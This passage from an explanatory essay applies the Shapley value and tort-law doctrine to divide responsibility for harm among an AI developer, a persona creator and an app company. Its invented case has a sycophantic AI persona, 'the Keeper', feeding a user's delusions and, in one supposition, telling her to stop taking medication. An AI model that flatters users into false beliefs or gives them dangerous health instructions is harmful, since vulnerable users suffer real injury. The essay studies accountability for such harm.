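In the first row, D arrives alone and adds 10. L then adds 40, bringing the total to 50, and P adds another 50, bringing it to 100. Every row adds up to 100, so the averages do too. The developer's share is $35,000, Laura's is $45,000 and the app company's is $20,000.

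Splitting the harm into parts gives the same result. D causes 10 by itself and L causes 20. Together they cause 50, which is 20 more than the sum of their separate harms. By the same reasoning, 10 depends on D and P together, another 10 on L and P together, and the remaining 30 on all three. If the contributors to each part share it equally, the totals are again 35 for D, 45 for L and 20 for P.

*Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) proposes limits for any fair division. Nobody's share should be less than the harm they would have caused alone, or more than the harm they added to what the others would have caused. D's share must therefore be between 10 and 70, L's between 20 and 80, and P's between 0 and 50. The paper applies the same limits to groups of contributors. The Shapley shares satisfy all of these limits, but so would 60 for D, 30 for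 L and 10 for P. An investigator therefore needs a further reason to choose the Shapley value.

The shares are also only as reliable as the scores. Suppose another investigator thinks D and L would have caused 70 without the custom persona and memory, instead of 50. The shares become about 38 for D, 48 for L and 13 for P. The app company's share falls by a third because one estimate of a hypothetical outcome changed.

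*From Verification to Causality-based Explications*, a 2021 survey, suggests a more modest use for such figures, since a responsibility score may have no meaning in itself and still rank causes by importance. In the invented case, L comes first and P last with either estimate, but even this ranking isn't secure. If the scores for D alone and for D and P together were each 10 points higher, and the score for D and L together stayed at 50, D and L would tie at 40.

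### When causes overlap

Removing one contributor at a time overcounts the harm in Laura's case, but in other cases it can miss the harm entirely. In a standard legal example, two people carelessly start fires that merge and destroy a house. Either fire alone would have destroyed it, so removing one changes nothing, and neither person counts as responsible under this test.

Suppose Laura and the Keeper each told Ines to stop taking her medication, and either instruction would have been enough to make her stop. The harm is 100 with either instruction alone or with both. Removing one instruction therefore makes no difference, but the Shapley value still assigns 50 to each, because it averages the 100 that each adds when it comes first and the zero it adds when it comes second.

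Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, also consider three people leaning on a parked car, any two of whom could push it off a mountain. No one person is necessary or sufficient. Many lawyers would still call each of them a cause under the NESS test, which asks whether something was a *necessary element of a sufficient set*. Any two people form a sufficient set, and each is necessary to it. The NESS test identifies the causes but doesn't measure each person's share, which the Shapley value sets at a third.

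In their pollution example, three firms release a chemical into a pond, where the fish die once the water contains 75 units. One firm releases 50 units and the other two release 30 each. Only the first firm's release is necessary to kill the fish, so the removal test puts all the blame on that firm, although it could not have killed them alone. The Shapley value gives it two-thirds of the blame and each of the others a sixth.

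Courts accept some of this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causation in the Law*, they consistently hold culpable people liable when each one's act was sufficient for the harm, as with the two fires. They are inconsistent about whether a small contributor is liable when someone else's act was sufficient on its own. Weigand (2019), in *Tort Law—The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation*, warns that looser tests could find causation where conduct was neither necessary nor sufficient. The two smaller polluters' conduct was neither, so anyone who shares this worry will object to assigning each of them a sixth of the responsibility. This objection is weaker against holding the developer responsible in Laura's case, because removing the model's sycophancy would have prevented most of the harm.

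### Fault, foresight and a member's own part

Laura's causal share of 45 would be the same whether she believed in the Keeper or had made it up to sell courses, provided her followers reacted in the same way. It would also be the same whether or not Ines had told her about the earlier psychotic episode. If Ines had, Laura could foresee harm to Ines in particular, whereas the developer could foresee only that some users would become ill. The app company's causal share of 20 also doesn't depend on how easily it could have prevented the harm. If Ines's sister had complained in February and the company could have switched off the memory that afternoon, most people would blame the company more, but its share would not change.

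Ferey and Dehez account for fault by weighting the contributors. Suppose a judge considers Laura twice as culpable as each of the others and gives her double weight in dividing each part of the harm she shares. She still bears the whole 20 that she would have caused alone. Her share rises to 55, while the developer's falls to about 29 and the app company's to about 16.

Ferey and Dehez find the same logic in an English case from 2001, *Webb v Barclays Bank*. A woman with a leg weakened by polio fell on her employer's forecourt, and negligent medical advice then led her to have the leg amputated. The court attributed the £53,945 of harm from the fall to the bank. It attributed 25% of the further £112,008 from the amputation to the bank and 75% to the hospital trust. This division fits a weighted Shapley value, but Ferey and Dehez also show that, in such cases, weights can be found to fit any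 division within the limits they set. The match therefore shows that their method can describe the judgment, but it doesn't show that the judges' percentages were right.

Ines's own part is harder to score because her earlier illness is a vulnerability, not something she did wrong. That weighs against adding her as a fourth contributor, which would reduce what the others owe her. Her illness could still reduce the damages if she might have relapsed anyway. Ferey and Dehez cite *Steinhauser v. Hertz* (1970), in which the defendants could explore whether a plaintiff diagnosed with a "chronic schizophrenic reaction" would have developed schizophrenia without the accident. If the expected harm without the three contributors were 15 instead of 0, the investigator would subtract it first and divide only the remaining 85.

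Her repeated requests for new replies are conduct, so a defendant would probably emphasise them. Tesla made a similar argument after a driver using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, bent down to look for his phone and hit two people, killing one. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports that jurors assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver and 33% to Tesla. If the driver had sued, his share would have prevented him from recovering any damages in most states. A judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

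Comparing Ines to a distracted driver works poorly if she was already psychotic when she rejected the sceptical replies, because she would have been much less able than the driver to act differently. The dates of those replies and of her first symptoms therefore matter more than the number of replies she rejected.

### If the app company cannot pay

Suppose the app company files for bankruptcy and has no money left for Tom and Ines. Its contribution to the harm is still 20, but someone else has to bear the cost.

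| Rule | Developer pays | Laura pays | Tom and Ines lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pays only their own share | $35,000 | $45,000 | $20,000 |
| The others cover the missing share in proportion | $43,750 | $56,250 | $0 |

In the second row, the developer and Laura split the whole $100,000 in the ratio of 35 to 45, or 43.75% and 56.25%. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, an influential summary of American law, includes both approaches among five alternatives because states differ. A stricter rule lets the victims collect everything from any one defendant, so the developer would owe the full $100,000 if Laura had no money either. One objection to this rule, raised in testimony to the Pennsylvania General Assembly, is that someone only 1% at fault could have to pay for all of the harm.

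Making the victims absorb the loss seems worse in this case, because they had no say in which company built the Keeper, while Laura chose that company and the developer accepted it as a customer. Zavos argues that if a victim is partly at fault, everyone who remains, including the victim, should bear the missing share in proportion to fault. Suppose a jury assigned 10% to the victims, 31.5% to the developer, 40.5% to Laura and 18% to the app company. The victims would then bear about 12% of the loss, instead of 28% if the app company's whole share fell on them.

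The choice of rule can also affect how carefully companies behave. Jacob and Lovat, in *Economic Analysis of Liability Apportionment Among Multiple Tortfeasors*, study a firm and its supplier, who are related much like the app company and the developer. They find that the efficient division of liability depends partly on how solvent each is. A developer that may have to pay for a bankrupt customer has a reason to check what that customer is building.

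### The case for and against numbers

The best argument for assigning numerical shares of responsibility is that courts already do it, usually without a formula. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who had used social media compulsively since childhood. Meta's share was 70% (Michigan Public, *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million*, 2026). The judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and Meta has since appealed (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

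Jurors reached the 70% by dividing the damages between two companies. They were not dividing the woman's illness among all its causes, though they had also heard evidence that she suffered abuse at home. A table of scores would at least show which causes a percentage covers and let someone who disagreed identify the score they would change.

Supporters of the Shapley value also argue that it follows from principles most people would accept. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) uses three: the shares add up to the group's total, renaming people doesn't change their shares, and nobody's share falls if the harm they add to every combination of people stays the same or rises. Only the Shapley value satisfies all three. *Responsibility based allocation of cartel damages* (2023) makes a similar case for using it to divide compensation among companies that fixed prices. The method is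 more convincing there because sales records can help economists estimate what prices would have been without the cartel, while nobody has comparable records for estimating what Tom would have believed.

*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) proposes a different method, which never blames anyone too much by its own standard but doesn't always assign all the harm. With Laura's scores, it would assign only about 33 of the 100 points. That may be reasonable caution in assigning blame, but using the method to divide a hospital bill would leave most of the bill unpaid.

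A more practical objection is that Shapley shares depend on how the investigator counts the contributors. If Laura had built the Keeper herself, she would answer for both L and P, which suggests a share of 65. But counting her as one contributor from the start gives her 60 and the developer 40. Similarly, if one company had both trained the model and built the Keeper, its share would be 50 as one contributor and 55 as two. These shares differ even though the same things happened to Tom and Ines. Investigators should therefore decide who counts as a separate contributor before they see the results.

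Adding contributors also makes the evidence much harder to gather. Three contributors need eight scores, but adding the four followers would raise that to 128. *Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation* (2026) notes that Shapley values can be impractical to compute in general. A computer could easily handle 128 scores, but an investigator would have evidence for very few of them.

These objections matter less when damages have to be divided, because without a calculation, a jury would choose the percentages by instinct. They matter more for moral blame, where nobody needs a percentage and an investigator can instead describe what Laura knew about Ines when she sent her the link.
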